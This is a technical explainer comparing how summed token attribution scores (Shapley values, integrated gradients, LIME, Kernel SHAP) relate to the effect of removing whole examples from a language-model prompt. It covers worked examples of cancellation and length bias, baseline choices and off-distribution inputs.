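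When the perturbations are whole blocks, dividing each block's ablation effect among its tokens in any way gives zero error. These token scores sum to $v(N) - v(\varnothing) + R$, where $R$ is the remainder left by the crossing terms, so they are complete only if $R$ is zero. Otherwise, a method has to give up either completeness or exact agreement with ablation.

### What the impossibility theorems cover

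*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that for any complete and linear method, including SHAP and integrated gradients, someone who sees only the scores can in general do no better than random guessing about certain aspects of the model's behaviour. *Linear* here means that if the model is a sum of functions of single features, each feature's score depends only on its own function.

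The theorem concerns small changes to one feature. A user must use the scores to choose between two hypotheses, for instance that the output rises or that it falls as feature $j$ moves slightly from its present value. Bilodeau and colleagues judge the choice by its worst performance over all the models that fit each hypothesis. They assume continuous inputs, a baseline with some weight outside the neighbourhood of the present value, and a class of models rich enough to include many piecewise linear functions, as ordinary neural networks are. Under these assumptions, models with the same scores can behave in arbitrarily different ways near the input, and models with different scores can behave identically there.

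Completeness makes the scores depend on the model's behaviour all the way from the baseline to the input, and that behaviour can change far from the input without changing near it. A positive score therefore does not show that increasing the feature would raise the output, and a score of zero does not show that the model ignores the feature. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a clinical-trial analysis in which Liu and colleagues took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility criterion had no effect on the outcome. Under the theorem, that conclusion does not follow without further assumptions.

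The theorem does not show that summed scores fail to predict the effect of removing a whole example, because removal changes many tokens at once and moves them all the way to the baseline. If tokens inside the example do not interact with tokens outside it, the summed scores predict that effect perfectly. The theorem also describes a worst case over a rich class of models, so it does not show how often a trained language model comes close to that worst case.

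A similar ambiguity does exist for sums, as two small models show. Let $x_1$ and $x_2$ represent two passages, with both variables equal to 1 and a baseline of zeros. The first model outputs their average and the second outputs their product. Integrated gradients and Shapley values both give each passage ½ in either model. Removing one passage lowers the output by ½ in the first model and by 1 in the second, but a reader who sees only the scores cannot tell which model produced them. Conversely, $x_1x_2$ and $x_1x_2^2$ have identical ablation effects but different integrated gradients scores.

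In *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability*, Huang and Marques-Silva (2023) call a feature irrelevant if it belongs to no minimal set of features whose values guarantee the prediction. They prove that, for any number of features above two or three, some true-or-false functions have Shapley values that mislead about which features are relevant. Their theorems concern single features and do not address sums.

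Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know and then running the model repeatedly to find out. Measuring the net effect of each demonstration in the ten-shot prompt this way takes only eleven runs: one with the full prompt and ten that each leave out one demonstration. Integrated gradients usually needs more steps than that.

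## Calculated examples of cancellation and length bias

Readers can check a summed score against ablation, by hand if the model is simple enough. In the examples below, each output is a sum of a few interaction terms, in logits, and the baseline output is 0. Token scores are Shapley values unless otherwise stated.

Integrated gradients gives the same scores in these cases. Hama, Mase and Owen (2022) proved in *Model free variable importance for high dimensional data* that it matches the Shapley values for any product in which the model applies the same function to every token's switch before multiplying. For instance, if an effect needs ten tokens at once, each token gets a tenth of it, even if the model squares every token's switch first. If the model squares only one token's switch, as in the earlier case of $x_1x_2^2$, the two methods give different scores.

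### Opposite signs inside one example

Suppose an example has two tokens that don't interact with each other or with anything else. One raises the output by 3 and the other lowers it by 3, so their scores are +3 and −3, which sum to 0. Deleting the example also changes the output by 0, so the sum matches the net effect exactly.

A summed score of 0 does not show whether the model uses an example's tokens. Two tokens that score +3 and −3 sum to 0, and so do two tokens that the model ignores. The sum of absolute values separates these examples, giving 6 for the first and 0 for the second. The difference matters when someone shortens an example instead of removing it. If a retrieval system cuts off the token that scores −3, the output rises by 3, even though the full example had no net effect.

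*XU-RS* (2026) attributes a language model's uncertainty to its input tokens. It ranks tokens by a norm of their contributions, which is never negative, but uses the signed sum to check the total against the change in output. The norms would fail that check because they omit the signs needed for the total to match.

Cancellation can also happen within a single token. Integrated gradients scores each coordinate of a token's embedding, and if two coordinates contribute +3 and −3, they sum to a token score of 0. Taking the absolute value of the token score afterwards cannot recover what cancelled. *A Multilingual Perspective Towards the Evaluation of Attribution Methods* (2022) notes that some earlier studies combine the coordinates with the mean and others with the $L_2$ norm (the square root of the sum of squares). For this token, the mean is 0 and the norm is $\sqrt{18}$, or about 4.2.

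The sum of absolute values depends on the unit. In this example, it is 6 over coordinates and 0 over tokens. Similarly, if a tokenizer splits one word into two pieces that score +3 and −3, the sum is 6 over the pieces and 0 over the whole word. The signed sum is 0 at every level, which is an advantage, and also a reason to be careful with any number presented as a measure of how much the model "used" a passage.

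### A zero sum for an example that matters

Now let example A have two tokens, $a_1$ and $a_2$, and let example B have one token, $b$. The output has three terms:

- $a_1$ adds 0.5 by itself.
- $a_2$ subtracts 1 by itself.
- $a_1$ and $b$ together add another 1.

The full output is 0.5. The Shapley value splits the shared term equally, so $a_1$ gets $0.5 + 0.5 = 1$, $a_2$ gets $-1$ and $b$ gets 0.5. A's summed score is therefore $1 - 1 = 0$.

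But removing A leaves only $b$, which has no effect alone, so the output falls from 0.5 to 0 and A's ablation effect is 0.5. If A is the only example present, the output is −0.5. A is therefore harmful by itself but helpful alongside B, and its summed score is the average of those two effects, which is 0. The group Shapley value of A is also 0, so treating whole examples as the players would not have revealed these effects either.

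The summed score can also have the wrong sign. If $a_2$ subtracts 1.2 instead of 1, A's summed score is −0.2, but its ablation effect is +0.3. Pruning a prompt by deleting every example with a negative sum would remove A and make the output worse.

Deleting one token at a time gives the correct total here. Removing $a_1$ lowers the output by 1.5 and removing $a_2$ raises it by 1, for a net decrease of 0.5. This method is exact whenever no term contains more than one token of the example, but it can be very inaccurate otherwise.

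### Nine tokens against one

Suppose example A has nine tokens and example B has one, and the output rises by 1 only when all ten are present. A might be an instruction and B the value it applies to. A third example, C, has one token that adds 0.5 regardless of the others. With all three examples present, the output is 1.5.

Each of the ten interacting tokens gets 0.1. A's summed score is therefore 0.9 and B's is 0.1, although neither has any effect without the other. C gets 0.5.

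| Score | A (nine tokens) | B (one token) | C (one token) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole-example ablation | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Summed Shapley values or integrated gradients | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Group Shapley value | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Summed LIME coefficients (long text, nearly equal weights) | about 0.41 | about 0.05 | about 0.5 |
| Summed effects of deleting one token at a time | 9 | 1 | 0.5 |

Ablation ranks B equal to A and above C, but the summed Shapley values rank B last, with a fifth of C's score. A reader who used the summed values to choose two of the three examples would keep A and C and get an output of 0.5, whereas keeping A and B would give 1. The group Shapley value correctly gives A and B equal scores, but it also gives C the same score, even though removing C lowers the output only half as much as removing A or B.

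Economists of data markets have studied the same arithmetic as a form of cheating. Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *Quotient Semivalues for False-Name-Resistant Data Attribution*, consider two providers whose datasets are worth 1 together and nothing apart. Each has a Shapley value of ½. If one of them splits its dataset among $k$ false names, and all the pieces are still necessary, its total rises to

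$$\frac{k}{k+1},$$

which is 2/3 for two names and 0.9 for nine. Most of the gain comes early. Going from one name to two adds about 0.17, and going from nine to ten adds less than 0.01.

In a prompt, the tokenizer does the splitting automatically. A rare surname split into four tokens gets a larger share of an interaction than a common one that takes up a single token. The share increases with the number of tokens the effect depends on, not with length alone. If A also contained 90 tokens that the model ignored completely, each would have an exact Shapley value of 0, and A's sum would still be 0.9.

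The direction of the bias depends on the method. Burnat and Davidson show that it reverses for the Banzhaf value, which is similar to the Shapley value but gives every subset of the other players equal weight. The total Banzhaf value for $k$ necessary pieces is $k/2^k$, so splitting one piece into nine reduces the total from ½ to about 0.02.

LIME falls somewhere in between. Mardaoui and Garreau (2020), in *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data*, worked out the coefficients that LIME's default text version converges to as the number of samples grows. It first draws at random how many distinct words to delete, with every number equally likely, and then chooses which ones. Suppose the output is 1 only when $p$ particular words are all present. In a long text, if LIME weights all its samples nearly equally, their formulas give each of these words a coefficient of about

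$$6\left(\frac{1}{p+1} - \frac{1}{p+2}\right).$$

For a single word this is 1, as it should be. For ten words it is about 0.045 each, so A's nine add up to 0.41, which is less than C's total. LIME and SHAP therefore rank A and C differently, though both rank B last. LIME's default weights would give somewhat different numbers.

There is still a serious argument for summing Shapley values. Lee, Tang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Faithful Group Shapley Value* that a group Shapley value depends on how the rest of the prompt is divided. Dividing A into three passages of three tokens lowers B's group Shapley value from ½ to ¼, because four blocks now have to be present instead of two, even though the prompt's text is the same. B's summed score is 0.1 under either division.

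Lee and colleagues, who write about groups of training data, prove that summing individual Shapley values is the only rule that satisfies five axioms. One axiom requires that a group's value not depend on how the other data are divided. Another is efficiency, which means completeness over the groups. How much this result supports summing depends on whether one needs efficiency. Ablation satisfies every axiom except efficiency, including the one about division, since removing B has an effect of 1 however the rest is divided. Someone who wants to know what a deletion will do doesn't particularly need the effects to add up to the total. The symmetry axiom also compares only groups of the same size, so it doesn't require A and B to get equal scores, which is the point in doubt in the nine-against-one case.

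*Union Shapley Value* (2025) extends the Shapley value to groups in a different way from summing, by measuring the impact of removing all of a group's members together.

### Weak scores over a long example

The token scores so far have been exact. In practice they are estimates, and tokens that do not affect the model's output still get small nonzero scores. Suppose this noise typically has an absolute value of 0.02. A long example has 100 tokens with no effect, each with an absolute score of 0.02. A short example has one decisive token that scores 1.0 and nine others with absolute scores of 0.02.

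The sums of absolute values are

$$100 \times 0.02 = 2.0 \qquad \text{and} \qquad 1.0 + 9 \times 0.02 = 1.18,$$

so the example that the model ignores wins easily. It would have won with only 60 tokens.

Signed sums do much better, because noise of random sign mostly cancels. If the $n$ token errors are independent, with mean 0 and standard deviation $\sigma$, their variances add:

$$\mathrm{Var}\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{n} \varepsilon_i\Big) = n\sigma^2, \qquad \text{so the standard deviation is } \sigma\sqrt{n}.$$

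The typical size of the summed noise is $0.02 \times \sqrt{100} = 0.2$ for the long example and 0.06 for the nine weak tokens of the short one. The signed sums are then about $0 \pm 0.2$ and $1.0 \pm 0.06$, so the short example almost always ranks first. Noise would need about 2,500 tokens to reach a typical size of 1.0 in a signed sum, but only 50 in a sum of absolute values.

This argument depends heavily on the errors being independent. If every pair of errors has a correlation of just 0.1, the standard deviation for 100 tokens rises from 0.2 to 0.66. If the method scores every token slightly too high, the total error grows in proportion to length, as it does with absolute values. Lee and colleagues show that the error of a sum over $s$ items is at most $\sqrt{s}$ times the $L_2$ norm of all the individual errors. With 100 errors of size 0.02 and none elsewhere, that norm is 0.2 and the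 bound is 2.0. The sum's error reaches this bound only when all the individual errors have the same sign.

Some correlation seems likely in a real prompt, because neighbouring tokens share context and a poorly chosen baseline affects all of them. The amount of correlation has to be measured.

In simulations by Jullum and colleagues, summed and group Shapley values differed more with three groups than with five pairs, which may reflect this effect. They suggest that having more features per group adds variance to the sum. The interaction weights could also explain the difference. If four of five interacting features are in one large group, that group gets 4/5 of the interaction by summing and ½ when scored as a group. With pairs, no group can hold more than two of the five, so the two scores stay closer together. The simulations don't separate these explanations.

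### A decisive token in a long example

An obvious response to length bias is to average. This creates the opposite error, dilution. Put the decisive token in an example with 99 weak ones, and compare it with an example that has five tokens of 0.05 each. Their mean scores are

$$\frac{1.0 + 99 \times 0.02}{100} \approx 0.03 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{5 \times 0.05}{5} = 0.05.$$

The mean ranks the short example, with its five weak tokens, above the long one. This order is wrong if the scores of 0.02 are noise and the tokens don't interact, because removing the long example then has an effect of 1.0, compared with 0.25 for the short one. The error appears once the long example has 33 tokens, or about two sentences. If the noise has random signs instead of being all positive, the long example's mean is even lower, at about 0.01.

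Published methods differ on whether to sum or average token scores. *TokenShapley* (2025) scores a sentence of the context by adding up the Shapley values of its tokens, while *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) averages the scores of all token pairs between two sentences. A source sentence of 100 tokens and an output sentence of ten form 1,000 pairs, so a single decisive pair with a score of 1.0 adds only 0.001 to the average. Dividing by the length of the source affects how sources rank for a given output sentence, because sources vary in length, while the length of the output sentence is the same for all of them.

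A compromise is to average only the $k$ highest token scores. This helped when Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured dilution in training documents in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*. With $k = 10$, the example with one decisive token among 100 scores 0.118, higher than the five weak tokens. But $k$ is hard to choose because a good value depends on how many tokens carry the evidence, which is usually unknown.

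### What each rule gets right and wrong

In the worked cases, each rule succeeds at least once and fails at least once. The cases leave out one situation, in which many weak scores reflect real effects. Suppose each of an example's 100 tokens actually adds 0.02 to the output. Removing the example lowers the output by 2.0, but a rule based on finding one strong token will miss this effect.

| Rule | Gets right | Gets wrong |
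|---|---|---|
| Signed sum | Gives 0 to tokens of +3 and −3, which have no net effect together; independent noise largely cancels | Gives 0 to an example whose removal costs 0.5; gives B 0.1 when its removal costs 1 |
| Mean | Gives the nine-token A and the one-token B the same score | Ranks five tokens of 0.05 above a decisive token among 100 |
| Sum of absolute values | Gives 6 to the tokens of +3 and −3, so their use is visible | Ranks 100 tokens of pure noise (2.0) above a short example with a decisive token (1.18) |
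| $L_2$ norm of the token scores | Ranks the decisive token among 100 (1.02) above the five weak ones (0.11) | Gives 0.2 to 100 tokens that truly add 2.0, less than to one token that adds 0.5 |
| Maximum | Finds the decisive token at any length | Gives 3 to the tokens of +3 and −3; gives 0.02 to the 100 tokens that truly add 2.0 |
| Mean of the ten highest | Finds the decisive token among 100 | Ranks ten tokens that truly add 0.05 each (0.5 in all) above 100 that add 2.0 |

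Ye and colleagues found the same overall trend whether they summed the token scores of a demonstration or took the maximum. Averaging the token embeddings before scoring also changed little, except for one method (the gradient multiplied by the input) on one task. But the demonstrations in their ten-shot prompts follow a common template, so their lengths probably differ little, and when all examples have the same length, the sum and the mean produce the same ranking. These results are therefore weak evidence about retrieved passages, where one may be ten times as long as another.

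### Does dividing by length solve the problem?

Dividing by length corrects length bias that comes purely from noise of constant size. The mean absolute score is 0.02 for the long example of 100 ignored tokens and 0.118 for the short example with the decisive token, so the short example correctly ranks higher. Adding more noise tokens to the long example would not change its mean.

Averaging doesn't correct the bias from interactions. In the nine-against-one case, the means are 0.1 for both A and B and 0.5 for C. C scores five times as high as either, although removing it has half the effect. The mean also misplaces A, which the sum ranked correctly.

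The mean also doesn't reliably measure importance per token, though one could argue that this is its purpose and that it matters to someone who pays for each token. The ablation effects divided by length are 0.11 per token for A, 1 for B and 0.5 for C. A person who used the means to decide how to save one token would drop B and lose 1, when dropping C would have lost only 0.5.

Dividing a signed sum by $\sqrt{n}$ is a more careful correction. Summed independent noise grows with the square root of length, so this division gives it the same typical size in every example. In the dilution case, ignoring noise, the example with one decisive token among 100 scores $1.0/\sqrt{100} = 0.10$, and the example with five weak tokens scores $0.25/\sqrt{5} \approx 0.11$. The order is still wrong, but only narrowly. This correction is better suited to testing whether an example's score stands out from noise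 than to measuring the size of an effect, because how easily an effect can be detected doesn't depend on its size alone.

A third option is to estimate the noise and subtract it, for instance by scoring irrelevant text of the same length. With absolute values, the score for the 100 ignored tokens would fall from 2.0 to 0, and the score for the short example would fall from 1.18 to about 0.98, close to its real effect of 1.0. This works only if the irrelevant text has as much noise as the example.

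All of these corrections assume that weak scores in a long example are noise. But a long passage can matter more simply because it contains more. If each of the 100 tokens truly adds 0.02, the sum of 2.0 is correct, and any correction that shrinks it introduces an error. The token scores are the same whether the contributions are real or noise, but removing the passage and running the model again can distinguish the two. The output falls by 2.0 if the contributions are real and hardly changes if they are noise.

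## Experiments on baselines and on inputs with tokens removed

The worked cases used exact scores and a baseline output of 0. With a real model, a researcher has to choose a substitute for missing text and then rely on the model's output for inputs that contain it. Either step can change a summed score even when the prompt and the model stay the same.

### The baseline and the length of an example

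Take a model whose output is a constant plus one contribution from each token:

$$F(x) = b + \sum_i w \cdot x_i,$$

where $x_i$ is the embedding of token $i$ and $w$ is a fixed vector of weights. If every position has the same baseline embedding $x'$, integrated gradients gives token $i$ the score $w \cdot (x_i - x')$. Moving the baseline to $x' + \delta$ changes every token score by the same amount, $-w \cdot \delta$, so an example's summed score changes in proportion to its length.

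Suppose a 50-token example has a summed score of 1 and a 5-token example has a summed score of 2. If the new baseline adds 0.1 to every token score, the sums rise by 5 and 0.5, to 6 and 2.5, and the ranking reverses. The mean scores both rise by 0.1, from 0.02 to 0.12 and from 0.4 to 0.5, so they keep their order. Averaging therefore protects a ranking from a shift in scores only if the shift is the same for every token.

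Both sets of sums are correct for this model, because each sum equals the change in output when its baseline replaces the example's tokens. But a sum may not match the effect of removing the tokens in a different way. Deleting tokens from this model is the same as setting their embeddings to zero, so the sums match deletion if the baseline is zero and can be far off if it isn't. If the model averages the contributions instead of adding them, deleting an example has the same effect as replacing each of its tokens with the average of the remaining tokens, so the baseline that matches deletion depends on the rest of the prompt.

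Integrated gradients multiplies each gradient by the difference between the token's embedding and the baseline, so a token whose embedding equals the baseline scores zero however the model uses it. SHAP with a fixed replacement also gives zero to a token that matches the replacement, because replacing a token with itself can't change the output. For example, a mask token marks the blank in a fill-in-the-blank prompt. With a mask-token baseline, it scores zero even though the model's answer depends on its position.

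Aghababaei, Nikadon and colleagues (2025) use the same property in *Application of integrated gradients explainability to sociopsychological semantic markers*, where they leave the markers for the start and end of a text unchanged in the baseline so that these get no score. A researcher could do the same with the question in a few-shot prompt by keeping it in the baseline and blanking only the demonstrations. The question's tokens would then score zero, and the demonstrations' scores would add up to $v(N) - v(Q)$, the total for a fixed question.

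### Zero, padding, mask and averaged baselines

Most experiments on baselines use two tests. *Comprehensiveness* is the change in output after removing the highest-scoring tokens, and a larger change is better. *Sufficiency* is the change after keeping only those tokens, and a smaller change is better.

Aghababaei and colleagues applied both tests to a RoBERTa model that rates how strongly a text expresses agency, meaning the pursuit of goals. They used 4,735 tweets and sentences from four datasets and computed integrated gradients with 300 steps. The four baselines were zeros, padding tokens, mask tokens and the average of all the embeddings in the model's vocabulary. The results were very similar, though the mask baseline was slightly but consistently the worst and the other three were about equally good.

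Enguehard (2023), in *Sequential Integrated Gradients*, found the opposite. He scored film reviews from three datasets (SST-2, IMDB and Rotten Tomatoes) with three sentiment classifiers (BERT, DistilBERT and RoBERTa), and removed the top 20% of tokens. Switching integrated gradients from a padding to a mask baseline raised comprehensiveness in all nine pairings of dataset and classifier, by a factor of 1.5 to 2.9. For DistilBERT on SST-2, it rose from 0.251 to 0.445.

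A third test in the same experiments, the change in log-odds, is harder to compare across baselines. The gradient multiplied by the input uses no baseline, but its log-odds result for BERT on Rotten Tomatoes also changed, from −0.806 to −0.438, probably because the test itself replaced tokens with padding in one case and with masks in the other. The method's comprehensiveness changed by less than 0.01 in every combination, so the comprehensiveness figures are more reliable evidence that the mask baseline helped.

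The reason the two studies disagree is unclear. Both include RoBERTa, so the architecture alone can't explain it. The number of steps probably doesn't either, since Enguehard's comprehensiveness for BERT on SST-2 hardly changed between 50 steps (0.345) and 250 (0.352). The difference could come from the tasks, since one study explains an agency rating and the other a sentiment class, or from Aghababaei and colleagues' ranking of tokens by absolute score. The best baseline may also simply depend on the model and its training. Enguehard argues that a mask token should be about equally close to every word, because the model learned to fill it with any word, whereas an untrained padding token could be closer to some words by chance. That argument doesn't apply to models such as GPT-2, which have no mask token.

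Another common criterion is that the model's output on the baseline should be near zero. Sinha Roy and Kundu (2024), in *Uniform Discretized Integrated Gradients*, measured this output for inputs of different lengths:

| Input length (tokens) | Output on mask tokens | Output on padding tokens | Difference per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.36 | 1.40 | 0.04 |
| 10 | 0.48 | 0.97 | 0.05 |
| 25 | 0.05 | 0.80 | 0.03 |
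| 50 | 0.08 | 0.69 | 0.01 |
| 100 | 0.07 | 1.12 | 0.01 |

By completeness, switching from padding to mask tokens raises the sum of the token scores by 1.05 for a 100-token input. If the increase were spread evenly across tokens, a 50-token example would gain about 0.5 and a 5-token example about 0.05. The shift per token is smaller than the 0.1 in the linear illustration and varies with length, but it could still reorder examples whose scores are close. A baseline output near zero would not prevent this, because it fixes only the total.

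These experiments provide little evidence about sums, because comprehensiveness and sufficiency depend only on the order of the token scores. Adding 0.1 to every signed score raises the sum for a 50-token example by 5, but the tests can't detect this change because the order stays the same.

The number of integration steps can also change the error in the total with little effect on test results. In Enguehard's experiment, going from 50 to 250 steps reduced the gap between the total of the scores and the change in output from 0.304 to 0.055, with almost no effect on comprehensiveness. Aghababaei and colleagues likewise found nearly identical test results from 50 steps upward, while the error in the total kept falling until about 300. This error matters to anyone who adds the scores, even though it can be ignored when they are only used to highlight words. Few-shot prompts in which one demonstration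 is known to be decisive allow a more direct comparison of zero and padding baselines.

### Discretized and sequential integrated gradients

Integrated gradients also depends on the path from the baseline to the input. The midpoint of a straight line between a padding token and the word *good* is a vector that corresponds to no word, and the model never saw such vectors in training. *Discretized Integrated Gradients for Explaining Language Models* (Sanyal and Ren, 2021) replaces the line with a path that stays closer to real words. At each step, the method selects one of the current word's nearest neighbours in the vocabulary, then adjusts that neighbour's coordinates so that each one moves steadily toward the baseline. For DistilBERT on SST-2, this reduced the average distance between points on the path and the nearest real word from 0.344 to 0.229.

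Sanyal and Ren report that, with a padding baseline, the new path also beat integrated gradients and the other gradient methods on the removal tests in eight of nine combinations of model and dataset.

Enguehard proposes a different change. Integrated gradients moves all the words away from the baseline at once, so the intermediate sentences may mean something quite different from the original. *Sequential integrated gradients* keeps every word but one at its real value, moves that word from a mask token to its real embedding, and then repeats this for the next word. His comprehensiveness results for DistilBERT allow a comparison of all three paths with both baselines:

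| Method and baseline | SST-2 | IMDB | Rotten Tomatoes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients, padding | 0.251 | 0.186 | 0.208 |
| Integrated gradients, mask | 0.445 | 0.534 | 0.341 |
| Discretized, padding | 0.310 | 0.297 | 0.257 |
| Discretized, mask | 0.384 | 0.304 | 0.273 |
| Sequential, padding | 0.466 | 0.585 | 0.378 |
| Sequential, mask | 0.473 | 0.564 | 0.331 |

With a mask baseline, ordinary integrated gradients beat the discretized version in all nine combinations. Staying close to real words therefore seems to matter less than the choice of baseline, at least on this test.

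This also weakens the case for Sinha Roy and Kundu's own method, which spaces the points of a discretized path more evenly. Their method uses a mask baseline, but their integrated gradients results for SST-2 match Sanyal and Ren's to three decimals, which used a padding baseline. The comparison therefore changes both the path and the baseline. Sinha Roy and Kundu's method scores 0.389 for DistilBERT on SST-2, less than the 0.445 that Enguehard got from ordinary integrated gradients with a mask baseline.

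Scores computed along discretized paths are also poorly suited to summing. Sinha Roy and Kundu report that, for Sanyal and Ren's method, the sum of the scores differed from the change in output by a median of 30% to 110% of that change, depending on the model and dataset. For their own method, the median was 15% to 31%. Both methods satisfy completeness in theory but use coarse approximations in practice.

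Sequential integrated gradients has a simpler relation to ablation. Only one word moves along each path, so completeness applies to each word separately, and a word's score before normalisation is

$$\phi_i = v(N) - v(N \setminus \{i\}),$$

with a mask token as the replacement. This is exactly the effect of masking that word alone. A researcher could get the same scores for a 25-word sentence from 26 runs of the model, without gradients, whereas the sequential method with 50 steps needs 1,250 gradient evaluations.

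Adding these scores therefore has the same problem as adding the effects of single deletions, which gave 9 instead of 1 for A in the nine-against-one case. In Enguehard's data for BERT on SST-2, the sum of the scores over a whole text differed from the total change in output by 4.82, compared with 0.304 for ordinary integrated gradients with the same number of steps. His method then divides all the scores by their norm. This preserves the ranking of examples within a prompt, but the sums are no longer in the units of the output.

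With a mask baseline, the sequential method had higher comprehensiveness than ordinary integrated gradients in seven of Enguehard's nine combinations. Aghababaei and colleagues found that the sequential method scored higher only on comprehensiveness for texts of up to about ten tokens, and that it took ten times as long. In a master's thesis also titled *Application of Integrated Gradients Explainability to Sociopsychological Semantic Markers*, Aghababaei describes what appear to be the same experiments but rates the sequential method as the most accurate, so the difference between the methods is probably small.

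### How often LIME and SHAP see a text without the example

The sum of an example's LIME or Kernel SHAP coefficients is a prediction of how much the model's output would change if only that example were removed from the text. The accuracy of this prediction depends partly on whether the regression included any texts similar to the one that remains.

Suppose the sampler drops each token with probability one half. It then removes a whole 20-token example in about one sample in a million ($1/2^{20}$). *Comparing Feature Importance and Rule Extraction for Interpretability on Text Data* (2022) describes LIME as using 1,000 samples per explanation. Those samples would almost certainly include no text without the example, so the sum of the regression's coefficients would be an extrapolation from texts that contain about half of the example's tokens.

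LIME's actual text sampler, which Mardaoui and Garreau analysed, first draws a number of words to delete, with all numbers equally likely. If $d$ is the number of distinct words in the text, the chance that $k$ particular words are all missing is

$$\frac{d+1}{d\,(k+1)},$$

which is about 1 in 21 for $k = 20$. A run of 1,000 samples would therefore include nearly 50 texts without the example. But these are mostly samples in which LIME happened to delete almost everything. In a text of 200 distinct words, they contain on average only 8 of the other 180. LIME's weights, which favour texts close to the original, reduce their influence on the fit further.

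Kernel SHAP's weights have the opposite effect. Summed over all patterns of the same size, the weight on patterns with $s$ tokens present is proportional to

$$\frac{1}{s\,(n-s)},$$

which is largest when the text is nearly full or nearly empty. For the same 200-token text, about a fifth of the total weight falls on patterns without the example, not counting the two patterns that have infinite weight. These patterns contain on average only 4 of the other 180 tokens.

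To see how much the sampling can matter, suppose the output is 1 if at least one of the example's 20 tokens is present and 0 otherwise. The example's tokens don't interact with tokens outside it, and removing the whole example lowers the output by 1.

| Sampling or weighting of texts | Share without the example | Other tokens present in that share, out of 180 | Summed score of the example |
|---|---|---|---|
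| Coin flip for each token | 1 in 1,048,576 | 90 | 0.00004 |
| LIME's text sampler, equal weights | 1 in 21 | 8 | 0.26 |
| Kernel SHAP's weights | 1 in 5 | 4 | 1 |

When coin flips determine which tokens are removed, some of the example's tokens nearly always remain, so the example seems worthless. Kernel SHAP gets the right answer because it gives enough weight to texts with none of the example's tokens.

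Kernel SHAP still provides little information about the text an ablation would produce. Under both LIME's sampler and Kernel SHAP's weights, the share of texts that lack the example but keep at least half of the other tokens is less than one in ten million. If the example's effect depends on the other passages, texts containing 4 or 8 of their tokens provide little information about it. Scoring each example as a single piece avoids the problem because coin flips would then leave it out of half the samples.

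### Unfamiliar inputs

A text with only 4 of its 200 tokens left is *off-distribution*, meaning that it differs from the data on which the model was trained. A common objection to removing tokens is that when the model's output falls, one can't tell whether it fell because useful information was removed or because the input was unusual.

Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, think this objection is too weak. They argue that for a given trained model, the cause of the fall isn't ambiguous, because the removal changed the prediction. The problem, in their view, is that people expect an explanation to reflect what the model learned from its data, but the model's response to unfamiliar inputs also depends on accidents such as its random initialisation. For instance, suppose someone trains BERT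 to classify single words by sentiment, then explains its decisions by replacing the word with a mask token. Every explanation compares the prediction with the model's output on a lone mask token, an output that the sentiment training did nothing to shape.

This problem matters more when the score is meant to show what the model learned to rely on than when it is meant to show what a deployed model will do without a passage. In the second case, the user needs the model's actual response, including any accidental effects of removing the passage.

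Hase and colleagues tested how unfamiliar inputs are to a model when tokens are removed in different ways. They trained ten copies each of BERT and RoBERTa on two tasks, classifying film-review sentiment (SST-2) and deciding whether one sentence follows from another (SNLI). They then removed 20%, 50% or 80% of the tokens at random in five ways: blocking attention to them, replacing them with mask tokens, deleting them, setting their embeddings to zero, and averaging the prediction over plausible replacement words. Each method removed the same tokens, so they attributed differences in accuracy to how unfamiliar the inputs were.

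Blocking attention and using mask tokens preserved accuracy best. On SST-2, BERT's accuracy was up to 10.45 points lower with zero embeddings than with mask tokens, and RoBERTa's was up to 4.72 points lower with tokens deleted than with attention blocked. These results suggest caution about zero baselines for BERT-like models. Averaging over plausible replacements was often more than 10 points worse than the best method, but the inputs may still have looked natural. For example, replacing *dull* with *funny* can make a natural sentence with the wrong sentiment.

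As a remedy, they added a copy of every training input with the same label but most of its tokens removed. Training on these copies made BERT up to 22.9 points more accurate on SNLI inputs with missing tokens and nearly erased the differences between removal methods. It lowered accuracy on complete texts by an average of 0.7 points across six datasets.

The training also changed the measured importance of tokens. Hase and colleagues searched at random for the set of tokens whose removal most reduced the model's confidence. On BoolQ, a dataset of yes-or-no questions about passages, the average reduction was 55.78 points for ordinary models and 31.62 for those trained on partial texts. They take such differences as evidence that unfamiliar inputs strongly affect removal tests. But the extra training also teaches a model to answer from fragments, so it may learn to use backup evidence that makes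 any one set of tokens less necessary. The 24-point difference therefore can't be attributed entirely to unfamiliarity.

Vafa and colleagues independently proposed an equivalent form of training at about the same time. Jethani and colleagues instead train a separate model on partial texts and use it only to evaluate explanations. Hase and colleagues object that this separate model may not rely on the same features as the original. Their own remedy has a similar problem when the model to be explained is already in use, because retraining it produces a different model.

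One of their results concerns the $k$ tokens with the highest LIME scores, which have the largest summed score of any set of $k$ tokens. In nine of ten comparisons, random search found sets that preserved the model's confidence better, by up to 21.5 points, when both methods could run the model about 1,000 times. So the set with the largest sum often didn't have the largest joint effect. Interactions, sampling error and unfamiliar inputs could all contribute, and the experiment doesn't separate them.

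### Filling the gaps with plausible text

One of the three definitions of $v(S)$ introduced earlier averages over inputs that are plausible given the remaining text, in order to avoid unfamiliar inputs. Researchers call this *conditional* or *on-manifold* removal, and they call the resulting Shapley values on-manifold Shapley values.

Lin, Covert and Lee (2023) compare conditional removal with two simpler kinds, which use a fixed reference input or an average over many reference inputs, in *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions*. They prove that if two models agree on every realistic input, conditional removal gives both the same scores. The simpler kinds don't guarantee this, because they also use outputs on unrealistic inputs, where the models may differ. Slack and colleagues had used such differences to build models whose reliance on sensitive features LIME and SHAP fail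 to detect. Frye and colleagues showed that conditional removal can reveal this reliance.

Conditional removal is less stable when the input changes slightly. Suppose the model's output changes by at most $L$ times the size of a small change in the input. With either of the simpler kinds of removal, $v(S)$ has the same limit. With conditional removal, Lin and colleagues' limit rises to $L + 2BM$, where $B$ is the largest possible size of the output and $M$ measures how quickly the plausible fillings change with the visible text. Lin and colleagues describe these worst-case limits as conservative. Their experiments used synthetic, tabular and image data, so they don't show how large the effect is for text.

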